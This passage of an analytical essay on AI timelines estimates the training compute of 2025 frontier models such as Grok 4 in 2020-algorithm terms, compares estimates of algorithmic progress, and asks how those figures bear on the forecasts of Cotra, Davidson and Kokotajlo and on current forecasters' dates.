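Astral Codex Ten puts her assumption at about 30% a year, against a measured 200%, and attributes the gap to measuring progress against AlexNet, which later models could match easily. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why the choice of target matters. An old algorithm needs only modest extra compute to reach an easy target, so newer algorithms seem to save little. It might need an enormous amount to reach a hard target, which makes the same newer algorithms look far better.

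In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the rate from test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla scaling law in which each parameter and each token of training data counts for more every year. If a newer model has half the parameters and half the training data of an older one but performs as well, it has used a quarter of the compute, and the fit attributes the saving to better algorithms. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. The 95% interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, which would put Grok 4's training compute anywhere from 1e28 to 2e30 FLOP in 2020 terms.

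That interval may still be too narrow, because the method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) compares the fitted benefit of more data with the benefit in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed. The fitted benefit looks too small, so the method would attribute gains from data to better algorithms. As a first estimate, Whitfill suggests that the method overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. The rate is an exponent, so dividing it by nine would turn threefold a year into about 1.13 times a year. Grok 4's training would then be worth slightly less than 1e27 FLOP in 2020 terms.

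A later estimate is higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single measure of capability, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within the same Llama family, since Meta trained each family with a single recipe. k averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, so they concluded that efficiency improved sixfold a year.

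But the three Llama families gave quite different values of k. Using only Llama 2 gives an estimate of fourfold progress a year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, with an overall range of 1 to 50. Over five years, the difference between fourfold and twentyfold changes Grok 4's converted compute from 5e29 to 2e33 FLOP. The researchers were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out.

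Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated the progress that all developers share from the advantages of particular companies. Across 809 models, shared progress made compute 7.5 times more effective between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5 times a year. They also found that two models from the same company can easily differ fortyfold in how well they use compute, even after allowing for release date. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to any single model, including Grok 4, which could be well above or below the average.

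Their data also cast doubt on the physical figures. They report that training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B, which took about 8e23 FLOP, to GPT-4.5. That implies about 4e27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's actual training compute.

### Catching up with a known result

The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns of the dangers of advanced AI. For each capability level, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a trend line to the models that reached that level with record-low compute. The average across levels, weighted toward those the author trusted most, is a sixtyfold improvement a year between 2023 and 2025. The median level gives sixteenfold.

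This measures how quickly developers can reproduce what a larger model has already done, which is easier than doing it first. They can train the smaller model on the larger model's output, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The 3% leaves out the compute used to train the earlier model, which DistilBERT depended on. Some of the later models' scores may also come from training aimed at the benchmarks, or from longer reasoning before they answer.

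Catch-up rates help estimate how soon a small company could copy a frontier model, but they are the wrong rates for converting a frontier training run. The table shows how much the choice of rate matters, assuming each rate held for all five years.

| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Gain over five years | 5e26 FLOP in 2020 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3 | 4 | 2e27 |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 1.7 | 13 | 7e27 |
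| Davidson's assumption | 2 | 32 | 2e28 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 240 | 1.2e29 |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | 3.5 | 530 | 3e29 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 7,800 | 4e30 |
| MIRI, median level | 16 | 1 million | 5e32 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 800 million | 4e35 |

The last row would put Grok 4 close to Davidson's requirement for AI that can do every cognitive task. It is hard to believe that 2020 algorithms would have needed nearly a billion times more compute to match Grok 4.

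OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does much better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates from this difference that training efficiency improved by a factor of two to five a year, which would make Grok 4's training equivalent to between 2e28 and 2e30 FLOP at 2020 efficiency. This is only one pair of models on one test, and both were trained with a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. But unlike most of the evidence, the comparison starts with a 2020 model, so it covers almost exactly the right period.

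The Epoch AI article gives a rough guess that progress, including post-training, is now about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. It also expresses doubt that new algorithms alone could explain such a rate. At tenfold a year, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought close to a millionfold gain, and the two models' designs don't look that different. Better training data probably accounts for much of the gain. If so, the conversion also depends on whether "2020 algorithms" includes 2020 data, which the forecasts don't specify.

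### Gains that grow with scale

All the rates above assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by trying to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023.

They first took a small Transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3 and nearly every language model since, and undid recent improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. The separate savings, including the one from replacing an older type of network called an LSTM with the Transformer, multiplied to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together cut compute only 7.9-fold. Even with generous estimates for everything they hadn't tested, the total saving was under 100-fold.

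Then they trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the range they tested. Extrapolated to about 1e22 FLOP, the scale of a typical notable model in 2023, the advantage reached 352-fold. The Chinchilla study showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of data they used. Correcting this gave a second gain that grows with scale, worth 3.7-fold at 1e22 FLOP. All the other changes contributed a further 2.6-fold, bringing the total to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

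A large part of what looked like steady invention may therefore have come from using a few inventions at ever larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of developers who keep training bigger Transformers of the same modern design. The efficiency of these models appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a standard Transformer.

The size of these gains is uncertain. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 1e17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and the relationship between gains and scale might change over that range. The researchers also acknowledge that tuning large LSTMs more carefully might narrow the gap. For a better test, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls for efficiency measurements at several scales, which nobody has for frontier models.

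### What counts as a 2020 algorithm

The finding greatly affects the conversion because the Transformer dates from 2017. GPT-3 already had the Transformer's advantages, including those that appear only at large scale, so the 2020 baseline already includes the 352-fold gain. Of the gains in the reconstruction, only Chinchilla's 3.7-fold gain and part of the remaining 2.6-fold gain came later. Together they multiply to at most tenfold, which would bring Grok 4 to 5e27 FLOP, well short of 1e29.

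That leaves out two large improvements. Gundlach and colleagues mention an estimate of up to threefold for better data, and Epoch AI has estimated that reasoning training is worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Multiplying these by the earlier tenfold gain gives 300, which takes Grok 4 to about 1.5e29. This is close to the result from a threefold improvement a year, but that could easily be a coincidence. The gains probably overlap, as they did in the experiments, which would make 300 too high. But Chinchilla's correction should be worth more at Grok 4's scale than at 1e22 FLOP, which would make 300 too low.

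It is also unclear which later advances the allowance for tinkering covers. Experts from 2020 who had two to five years to experiment with the full amount of compute would probably have noticed that their models needed more data, as DeepMind did in 2022. If the baseline should therefore include Chinchilla's correction, Grok 4's training counts as about 4e28 FLOP. If it should also include reasoning training, which arrived in 2024, the figure falls to about 4e27. The choice of definition alone can change the estimate by one and a half orders of magnitude.

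There may also be no single exchange rate between physical and 2020 FLOP. Saying that Grok 4 took 1e29 in 2020 terms means that a developer using a 2020 recipe would have needed 1e29 FLOP to match it, and nobody has tried such a recipe near that scale. Other ways of counting have the same problem. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, and Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates fifteenfold. Starting from GPT-3, five years of growth at those rates gives 3e28 and 2e29, but the threefold progress in algorithms behind the first figure is an assumption.

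1e29 FLOP is a reasonable central estimate of the training compute of the best 2025 models, though it is uncertain by at least a factor of ten in either direction. Models released in 2026 probably used somewhat more.

### How much AI research these models can do

If Kokotajlo's requirement is right, models at this level should be transformative or close to it. The most relevant evidence is about AI research, because Cotra counts a model as transformative if it speeds up research enough to raise growth soon afterwards.

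In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads". That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise the work, and Anthropic rated it with its own models. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI.

A recent economic model suggests why these findings are compatible. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats research as a set of tasks that depend on one another, so those that only people can do hold back the rest. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by at most

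(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With the value of 0.61 used in the paper, automating 26% of tasks could raise output by at most 2.2 times. A tenfold increase would require automating at least 59%. Claude's 26% isn't quite the same quantity, since leading work under supervision is less than doing it alone, and Anthropic doesn't have unlimited compute. Both differences would keep the real gain below the limit.

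OpenAI said in September 2026 that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

Independent evidence is less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they suggest that running experiments is easier to automate than choosing which ones to run and interpreting the results.

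It is also unclear whether further automation would make progress accelerate by itself. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, AI research became self-sustaining with no growth in compute or human staff. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast AI becomes more efficient, which also makes Grok 4's compute hard to convert. The model leaves out the possibility that research would run short of compute for training and experiments. If many gains appear only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, that shortage could be serious.

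### What this implies for 1e29

By Cotra's original definition, AI isn't transformative yet, because world economic growth hasn't come close to rising tenfold. But she allowed a couple of years between a model that accelerates research and the technology that raises growth. A model trained in 2025 or 2026 hasn't had that long, so the lack of faster growth is only weak evidence against 1e29. The research results above are better evidence, since they show that people still have to direct the work and judge the results.

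Karnofsky's endpoint is AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, and the 2023 dialogue's is AI that can replace 99% of remote jobs. Both are clearly further away than a model that leads a quarter of the research at one AI company. Davidson's endpoint, which covers every cognitive task, is the most demanding. If the best models have already used 3e29 FLOP in 2020 terms, that amount hasn't been enough to reach any of these endpoints with the training and tinkering developers have done so far.

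Davidson's weaker milestone, AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, gives a stricter test. With Kokotajlo's gap of 100, it needs only 3e27 FLOP. Grok 4 exceeded that if algorithms improved by at least 1.5 times a year, and nearly every estimate of the rate is that high or higher. In 2023, Davidson valued 1% of cognitive tasks at $100 billion a year or more. On that basis, 20% should be worth at least $2 trillion a year, and AI developers' revenue is far below that.

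Revenue understates what AI is worth to its users, and nobody has measured the share of tasks directly. Still, this is the clearest sign that Kokotajlo's settings were too low, or at least that his number was too low for the endpoint in Davidson's model. A requirement of 1e30 or 1e31 FLOP with the same gap would put the 20% milestone at 1e28 or 1e29, about where the best models are now.

### Why the same evidence says little about 1e36

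Davidson's figure of 1e36 FLOP implies that models trained with 1e29 shouldn't be transformative, and they aren't. But a requirement of 1e31 or 1e33 implies the same, so this result doesn't favor 1e36 over those figures. Confirming 1e36 would require training runs within an order of magnitude or two of it that still didn't produce transformative AI.

His setting for the 20% milestone is easier to test. With his gap of 10,000, AI that can readily do a fifth of cognitive work needs 1e32 FLOP, about a thousand times more than the central estimate for Grok 4. If models reached that milestone with at most ten times more training compute than today, either his requirement would be too large or his gap too small. Claude's 26% of research at Anthropic is only weak evidence that this is happening, because AI research is a small part of the economy, AI companies have strong reasons to automate it first,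 and much of it is software work, where models are unusually strong.

### The lag between training and use

Someone who favours 1e29 can reply that even with enough compute, a transformative product takes time, because developers have to learn what a new model can do and companies have to change how they work. Kokotajlo expected "a few years of tinkering", and the definition of the requirement allows two to five years. If the best models first reached 1e29 in 2025, that period could last until 2030.

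The part of the reply about companies is convincing for economic growth, which can't rise until people use AI. It is much weaker for Davidson's endpoint, because his definition of "readily" already allows organisations a year to adapt and is based on what AI could profitably do after that, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

The part about tinkering has a different weakness. Grok 4's 5e26 physical FLOP becomes 1e29 only because developers have found better methods since 2020, including ways to train models on long tasks. A forecaster who counts those improvements as extra compute can't also treat all of that work as still to be done. Some of it clearly remains, such as giving models reliable memory over months and training them on less tidy projects. But effective compute will keep growing as developers do it. If a transformative system arrives in 2029 from training worth 1e32 in 2020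 terms, it will be hard to tell whether 1e29 would have been enough with the same tinkering.

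## How the training requirement changes the forecast date

To turn a training requirement into a date, a forecaster also needs to know how fast effective compute is growing. The wait is the number of orders of magnitude still to cover, divided by the number that developers cover each year:

Years = log10(requirement / starting compute) / log10(yearly growth)

GPT-3 is a convenient starting point because its training compute, 3e23 FLOP in 2020, is already in 2020 terms. Kokotajlo's 3e29 FLOP is six orders of magnitude higher, and Davidson's 1e36 FLOP is about twelve and a half orders of magnitude higher.

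According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it has grown 10.7-fold a year. John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in 2025, puts the model's original growth rate lower, at about 2.5-fold. The table gives the year in which the largest training run would reach each requirement if growth stayed constant.

| Requirement (2020 FLOP) | 2.5x a year | 3.6x a year | 10.7x a year |
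|---|---|---|---|
| 3e29 (Kokotajlo) | 2035 | 2031 | 2026 |
| 1e31 (Davidson's alternative case) | 2039 | 2033–34 | 2027 |
| 3e34 (rough midpoint of Cotra's weights) | 2048 | 2040 | 2031 |
| 1e36 (Davidson) | 2051 | 2042–43 | 2032 |
| Years between 3e29 and 1e36 | 16 | 12 | 6 |

The two estimates of the requirement still differ by a factor of three million, but developers now increase training compute tenfold in about a year. At this measured growth rate, the disagreement therefore moves the forecast date by about half as many years as it would at the expected rate.

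These are the dates when a large enough training run becomes possible, and a transformative system could arrive a few years later.

Cotra's own median was in the 2050s, well after the 2040 that the table gives for her midpoint at 3.6-fold growth. Her date is later because growth slows down in her model. According to Davidson, she assumed that spending on the largest training run would grow only 3% a year once it reached about $200 billion, while the compute that a dollar buys would double every two and a half years. If algorithmic efficiency also doubles that often, effective compute grows only 1.8-fold a year once spending slows. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes nearly four years, and going from 3e29 to 1e36 FLOP takes 26.

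### Whether growth mattered more than the anchors

In his Astral Codex Ten retrospective, Scott Alexander blames Cotra's late date mainly on her estimate of algorithmic progress. He argues that the choice between her horizon hypotheses matters little by comparison, because an error in a growth rate compounds every year.

An error in the growth rate compounds, but slowly compared with the gap between the two compute requirements. Underestimating annual growth by a factor of three makes the forecast too low by a factor of about 700 after six years. It would take almost fourteen years for the error to match the gap between 3e29 and 1e36 FLOP. In the table, correcting the growth rate from 3.6x to 10.7x a year brings the date for 1e36 FLOP forward by ten years, while keeping the old growth rate and lowering the requirement to 3e29 FLOP brings it forward by twelve.

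Alexander's main evidence is Crox's update of Davidson's model. He reports on Astral Codex Ten that the model predicted AGI in 2030 when Crox put in Epoch AI's growth figures, but he omits that Crox also cut the training requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP (with 2022 algorithms). Crox gives results for each change separately.

| Change to Davidson's model | Year AI can do all cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
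| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth figures | Late 2034 |
| Requirement of 2e32 | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The lower requirement changed the forecast date more than the faster growth did. Crox's headline date of 2030 is an average that also allows for growth to slow. His central scenario reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028, his aggressive one in 2026 and his conservative one around 2035.

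Crox estimated his requirement from the abilities of existing models, not from the brain. He judged that the best models of late 2024, which he put at about 1e27 effective FLOP, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He then used Davidson's estimate of how much more compute it takes to go from automating a few per cent of tasks to automating all of them. The result depends little on the 2.5% figure. If the true share was 1%, the requirement rises only to 5e32, because Davidson's curve climbs steeply at the start. The size of the compute gap between automating 1% and 100% of tasks matters much more. In the conservative scenario, Crox widens that gap from six orders of magnitude to eight, and the requirement rises to 1e35.

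This is a better starting point than the brain because it uses what models can do. But Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data. AI research is also probably easier to automate than most other work, so an estimate of the requirement for the whole economy based on AI research will tend to be too low.

His aggressive scenario, with full automation by the end of 2026, is almost certainly wrong. In his central scenario, AI would be able to automate at least 20% of AI research tasks by then. Anthropic's August figure of 26% for supervised work is close to that.

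### How partly automated research speeds up the forecast

Dividing by a constant growth rate also leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. Davidson built his model largely to include this. His median date for AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks is 2043, compared with the 2053 he gives for Cotra's framework, although both use the same distribution for the training requirement. The difference comes partly from higher spending on training and partly from AI helping with research.

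The model starts from an identity:

Effective compute in the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The growth rates of the three quantities add together. For hardware and software, Davidson estimates how much progress past research has produced. Each doubling of cumulative hardware research has led to about five doublings in FLOP per dollar. Each doubling of software research leads to about 1.25 doublings in the efficiency of algorithms, a number Davidson calls the returns to software.

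When AI can do about 6% of the world's cognitive tasks, investors "wake up" and spending rises faster. AI also starts to take over research tasks. If it automates a share x of them, research output is multiplied by something between

1 / (1 − x) and 1 / (1 − x)³

Automating 20% of the tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, and automating half of them multiplies it by 2 to 8. The lower value in each range assumes that people move to the remaining tasks and AI only keeps up with them on the automated ones. The upper value, like Tadepalli's limit, assumes unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks. Faster research produces better AI, which can automate more research.

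Davidson was mainly interested in takeoff, which he defines as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. He puts the gap between the two at 10,000-fold in effective compute. In his full model, crossing it takes about twelve years with human investment alone and about five with AI helping. When he runs the model many times with different inputs, the median falls to three years, partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work.

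The cube in the upper limit is a guess about how much the remaining human tasks slow research, and Davidson calls the evidence for it only weakly relevant. He also leaves out delays between developing an AI system and using it, which matter less in AI research than elsewhere because the people who build the systems are also their first users.

### Why a lower requirement also means a faster takeoff

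A lower requirement limits the gap between the effective compute needed for AI that can do 20% of tasks and the amount needed for AI that can do all of them. If AI that can do all tasks needs only 1,000 times more effective compute than today's largest run, and today's models can't yet do 20% of tasks, the gap must be smaller than a factor of 1,000.

Developers would also cross the gap faster. One of the quickest ways to enlarge a training run is to use a bigger share of the world's AI chips, but that share can't exceed 100%. Davidson thought there was room in 2023 to raise it by three or four orders of magnitude, and expected only one or two to be left by 2030. If AI turns out to be easy to develop, most of that room will remain when takeoff begins.

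*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives his probabilities for his own median requirement and for a much lower one.

| Length of takeoff | Requirement of 1e36 | Requirement of about 1e31 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

The change is noticeable but modest for a 100,000-fold drop in the requirement. Davidson warned that his probabilities were not robust, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. He also found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years from the model unless the requirement was at least 1e38 FLOP, Cotra's median for long horizons.

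A short takeoff isn't necessarily an early one. If the training requirement is held fixed, a narrower gap means that AI becomes useful for research later, so it has less time to speed up progress. In Davidson's model, narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delays its end by three years.

The dates for high and low requirements should be somewhat closer together than simple division suggests, because using more compute to run models can partly make up for a shortage of training compute. If AGI takes until after 2035, there will be enough chips by then to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best existing models. Developers could use those chips to make weaker systems more capable, for example by having each system attempt a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Davidson thought this could easily bring the date forward by five years if the requirement is 1e36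 FLOP, and by less if it is lower.

### Kokotajlo's settings

Kokotajlo suggested using a training requirement of 3e29 FLOP and a gap of 100 in Davidson's model, and doubling its returns to software from 1.25 to 2.5. He thought 2.5 fitted the evidence better, and Davidson had deliberately halved that figure to be cautious.

With Kokotajlo's settings, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and progress becomes explosive in mid-2028. Davidson's best-guess settings give full automation in about 2040. The twelve-year difference matches the simple calculation at 3.6-fold growth, but Kokotajlo changes more than the requirement. He also uses a narrower gap, which on its own would delay the date, and higher returns, which bring it forward.

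The figure for 2026 is the most useful one to check. Anthropic's 26% is much closer to Kokotajlo's 32% than to Davidson's forecast. In the median of Davidson's simulations, AI can't automate 20% of research tasks until around 2037. This is evidence that at least one of Kokotajlo's three settings was right, though it doesn't show which. One AI company's rating of its own work is also a weak measure of what AI could readily automate across the field.

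### The physical limit around 2030

All of these dates assume that developers can keep scaling up training runs. In 2024, Epoch AI studied how large a run could be by 2030. It estimated a range for each of the main constraints and concluded that a run of about 2e29 physical FLOP would probably be feasible.

| Constraint | Largest feasible run in 2030 (physical FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site (1 to 5 GW) | 1e28 to 3e29 |
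| Power across several US sites (2 to 45 GW) | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Supply of AI chips | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data, including images, audio and video | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Delays in moving data through the chips | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Its calculation starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4e25 FLOP to train on 16,000 chips drawing 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to use a quarter of the energy per operation, lower-precision arithmetic to halve that energy again, and training to last three times as long. The power needed would then rise only about 200-fold, to 6 gigawatts. US data centres together used about 20 gigawatts on average at the time.

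The limit is very close to Kokotajlo's number even without counting improvements in algorithms since 2020. If we count them at any reasonable rate, developers will pass the equivalent of 3e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms well before they reach the limit, if they haven't already.

Whether a training run in 2030 could meet Davidson's requirement of 1e36 FLOP depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency triples every year from 2020 to 2030, a run of 2e29 physical FLOP is worth about 1e34 in 2020 terms, which is roughly 80 times too small. If efficiency only doubles each year, the run is about 5,000 times too small. If it grows sixfold each year, the run exceeds 1e36. On the central estimate, 1e29 is therefore within reach by 2030 and 1e36 is not, but the uncertainty about algorithms is large enough that both could be.

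Suppose 1e36 is still out of reach in 2030 and the power available for training stops growing. Physical compute would then increase only as fast as chips become more energy-efficient, which has been about 1.28-fold a year. Developers would reach 1e36 in about 2033 if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, but not until about 2037 if that rate slowed to 1.5-fold. Such a slowdown is plausible when compute grows slowly, because researchers need compute for experiments and, as Gundlach and colleagues found, some algorithmic gains appear only as training runs grow.

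Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines* acknowledges that the requirement may be so high that no plausible growth in compute would reach it by 2035, but argues that AI could still become transformative by then if it helps researchers get past the bottlenecks. It describes seven scenarios in which transformative AI arrives by 2035. One requires only larger training runs, and two depend on a new approach to building AI. The paper argues that an early date is plausible because there are so many routes to it. This argument is weaker than it looks because several of the scenarios depend on AI automating a large part of AI research soon, so they could all fail for the same reason.

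### Power and spending in 2026

So far, power has grown faster than Epoch AI's projection required. In September 2026, Epoch ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts, 35 times the power used to train Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier. If the whole site trained one model for as long as Meta trained Llama, using lower-precision arithmetic, it could perform about 3e27 FLOP. Companies rarely use a whole site that way, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

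Training compute would have to grow about 2.9-fold a year to get from 3e27 FLOP in 2026 to 2e29 in 2030, slower than the fourfold trend Epoch AI was studying. The largest site by power would have to be about six times larger than Colossus 2, or a company would have to spread training over several sites.

Spending has also risen quickly. Epoch AI thought training at this scale would require companies to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, up 77% from the year before. Much of that pays for running models and ordinary cloud services rather than larger training runs.

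Another four years of 77% growth would take the total to more than $7 trillion a year, about 7% of the world's current output. Investors might accept this if AI were already doing a large share of the world's work. Davidson's model assumes they would after waking up. Otherwise spending has to slow before 2030. The 2026 data make 2e29 FLOP by 2030 look more likely than it did in 2024, but they aren't evidence that growth can continue at this rate for long afterwards.

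### How forecasters set dates now

Many forecasters now extend trends in what AI can do (such as METR's time horizons), in how much AI speeds up research, or in AI companies' revenue, instead of starting with an estimate of the training requirement.

For example, Kokotajlo's own group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts when companies will have an "Automated Coder", which it defines as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR had released a new version of its measurements. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his forecast by a similar amount. In a later update that year, the group reported that its dates had moved slightly earlier again.

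This model still uses a compute requirement, but derives it from a measured trend instead of a comparison with the brain. The forecasters decide how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need, then estimate the compute required from the relationship between horizons and effective compute. The hardest judgement is now how long the horizon must be. One forecaster might think a month is enough while another wants a year. If ten times more compute makes horizons three to five times longer, as estimated earlier, their compute requirements would differ by a factor of 35 to 180. At 10.7-fold growth, that would move the forecast date by about two years.

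This range is far narrower than that of the biological anchors, but it applies to a much narrower milestone. An AI system could replace every programmer at an AI company and still be unable to do most other jobs. After that point, the model has to estimate how soon AI will also be good at choosing which research to pursue and how much that will accelerate progress, and METR's trend provides much less evidence about either.

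The forecasters have therefore begun to use AI's effect on research as a second source of evidence. Their median estimate is that AI at the start of 2026 was worth as much to a leading company as having 1.6 times as many software engineers. This is closer to the quantity the forecast depends on, but one critic objected that there is too little evidence about the current figure, and about how it is changing, to narrow the range of dates much yet.

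Other groups forecast much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and people with strong forecasting records about AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, was October 2032 for what it calls the first general AI system.

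| Forecaster (2026) | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than top professionals in non-physical work | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | As above | 2050 |

The institute's two median dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, both would be later. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI had arrived before 2100.

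Different milestones explain some of the twenty-year spread, but probably not all of it. If training compute reached 1e34 FLOP in 2020 terms in 2030 and its growth then slowed as in the more pessimistic case above, it would reach about 5e39 FLOP by 2050, roughly a twentieth of Cotra's evolution figure. Few of the experts can have had a requirement that large in mind. More likely, they expect compute to grow more slowly or, like Erdil, doubt that compute determines the date.

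Epoch AI found a related disagreement when it compared forecasts of AI progress in 2025 with what happened. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But two forecasters can expect the same scores and still give very different dates if one thinks benchmarks are a good guide to progress towards human-level AI and the other doesn't. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize. Basing a forecast on measured trends instead of comparisons with the brain doesn't remove that disagreement, because the forecaster still has to decide how well a model must do on the tests before it can do the work.
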